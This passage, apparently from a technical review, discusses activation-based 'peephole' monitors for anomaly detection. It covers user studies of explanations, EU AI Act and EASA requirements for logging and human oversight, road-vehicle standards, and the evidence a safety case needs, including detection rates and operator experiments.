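However, every participant saw an explanation, so the study does not show whether people would have done better without one. Participants could also look for the defect in the photo themselves, which is easier than finding a fault in 16 channels of telemetry. CONVAD's answer depends on its named concepts, whereas a peephole's tags have no influence on the network's output. None of the experiments described here gave people a peephole, so its effect on their decisions is unknown.

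Ratings of an interface are weaker evidence. In *AnomalyExplainer Explainable AI for LLM-based anomaly detection using BERTViz and Captum* (2025), 10 of 13 users found a chatbot for explaining unusual log entries easy to use, and seven somewhat trusted its predictions. Seven either did not use the visual explanation tools, such as BERTViz's drawings of a language model's attention weights, or found them unhelpful. These answers can help a designer improve the interface, but they do not show that anyone found more anomalies.

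People's ratings of explanations can also differ from their performance, so a survey alone can miss an improvement. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared two ways of choosing similar examples to explain a classifier's predictions. With the new method, people took 12.93 seconds per item instead of 15.68, but they did not rate its explanations as significantly more helpful.

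### Logging and oversight in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

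The wording of the two main articles is quite general. The European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out the duty to record events automatically over a system's lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. The Commission's page on Article 14 sets out what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, including ignoring its output or stopping it. These rules involve three separate duties, and a developer could meet each of them without reading activations:

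| Duty | What the Act requires | One approach that uses no activations |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | People can follow the system's operation and detect anomalies (Article 14) | Checks on the input and output |
| Record | The system can automatically log relevant events (Article 12) | A log of inputs, outputs, alarms and software versions |
| Explain | People can correctly interpret the output (Article 14) | Clear instructions with measured error rates |

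Peepholes could contribute to all three. They would take little storage, but a log of tags is hard to interpret later without the matching projection, clusters and tag matrix. If engineers refit the clusters, "step fault" may cover different inputs than it did before, so the log would need to record the version of each component.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The developer does not have to prove that the bias is absent, and a warning in the manual might be enough to make operators aware of it. But the tutoring experiment shows why a developer should also measure how people respond to wrong tags.

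Many of the systems discussed so far would not fall directly under these two articles. For civil aircraft, the 2026 regulation instead requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules. The Act treats cars similarly. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial explainer, machinery has also moved to this approach, and the Commission is due to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. A reaction-wheel monitor on a scientific satellite probably falls outside both annexes, since neither has a category for spacecraft.

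The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it serves only purposes such as user assistance or efficiency. A monitor that triggers emergency braking would probably qualify, but one that only helps a mechanic find a worn part might not, even if both compute the same tags.

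### Guidance for aircraft and road vehicles

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more specific guidance, but much of it is still provisional. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA presents the paper as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, though it can refer to the paper in individual certification projects.

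The concept paper places explanations for development and for analysis after operations under AI assurance, and explanations during operations under human factors. This distinction is useful for peepholes because an engineer investigating an incident can spend a day comparing evidence maps from several layers, while a pilot may have seconds to read one message. Evidence that a display works for the engineer therefore does not show that it works for the pilot.

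In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which adds advanced automation with little or no human involvement, and accepted comments until August 12. A separate proposal from November 2025, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. According to Bailey's (2025) *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

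In September, EASA (2026) presented an overview to aviation authorities that includes questions they could ask a developer. These include whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, how the operator will detect declining performance or a shift in the data, and whether the expected human role is realistic when something goes wrong. EASA also asks for explanations suited to the situation, but the overview does not mention activations or semantic labels.

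It also proposes a sensible rule for AI tools used by aviation organisations. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Without that check, a tool whose output people rely on in a safety-related activity should meet a standard that matches the risk. By the same logic, a peephole that suggests which wheel to examine first would need less evidence than one that automatically switches a wheel off.

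Road vehicles have separate standards for two kinds of hazard. As Bensalem and colleagues explain, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a flipped bit. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when the system works as designed but the design is inadequate, as when a detector misses a pedestrian in fog. A peephole might help with either, but a developer would need separate evidence for each, because a peephole that detects injected bit flips may not detect a missed pedestrian.

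In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues found that existing standards and guidelines gave only high-level principles for learned components and left the concrete methods open to interpretation. ISO has since published ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification on AI safety in road vehicles.

### What a monitor would need to count in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. To count a monitor in a safety case, the developer has to show how much it reduces the risk, and this has to account for any step that depends on a person.

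Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 uses. The monitor catches 95% of these errors, and the operator responds correctly and in time to 80% of the resulting alarms. Together they prevent 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of the errors, which leaves 24 per million uses. Raising the monitor's detection rate to 99% would reduce this to about 21, while raising the operator's response rate to 90% instead would reduce it to about 15.

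Good tags could help with that second improvement, even if they add nothing to detection. But the developer would have to show this in tests with operators, and also count any harm from wrong tags and false alarms.

Tests of the 95% detection rate have to use faults like those in service. Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor detects at least 95% of such faults takes 59 independent faults if it catches them all, or 93 if it misses one. The satellite peephole has only one real anomaly so far, so its developers would have to rely heavily on injected faults and give reasons why these resemble real ones, including weak and slowly developing faults.

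The developer would also have to show that one failure cannot disable both the network and its monitor, for example through a shared sensor or damaged memory. The warning has to arrive early enough for someone to act, even when the monitor runs at its slowest on the actual hardware. A rule that suppresses alarms when confidence is low would need separate evidence, since it could suppress alarms for the most severe faults.

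The tags need measured error rates and tests with unlisted faults. If the safety case uses the tags to explain the network's errors, it also needs evidence that they are faithful to the network's computation.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) offers an experimental design from emergency medicine that is useful for human studies. Each participant worked through 12 trauma cases: three without AI, three with AI-organised information, and six with that information and recommendations. Three of the 12 recommendations were deliberately wrong, enough to measure over-reliance without making participants distrust the system. To make these errors realistic, the researchers placed them in borderline cases.

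A satellite version could show trained operators the same alarms with a correct tag, a wrong tag or no tag, varying which operator sees which version. It should record whether they switch off the right wheel, how long they take and whether they check the telemetry first. It should also include false alarms and a period with many alarms at once, because the plant experiment suggests that support can become less useful in those conditions. A group that sees only the reconstruction error for each wheel would show whether peepholes help more than a simpler display.

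The wrong tags should include mistakes the peephole actually makes, such as naming the first wheel when another has failed. They also need to be rare for at least some participants, because an operator who has seen 50 correct tags in a row may check the next one less carefully than someone who has just seen three wrong ones in 12.

Such experiments are needed even when an explanation is provably correct. *Why Not?* (2026) generates explanations of satellite observation schedules directly from the scheduling constraints. These explanations passed all four of the paper's correctness tests, but the paper did not test whether they help mission operators, which it leaves to future user studies.

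After an update to the network, the developer would have to recheck the clusters, tags and alarm threshold, but might not need to repeat the operator experiment if the error rates and display stay the same. If one tag becomes much less reliable, operators who learned to trust it would need to know before the next alarm.
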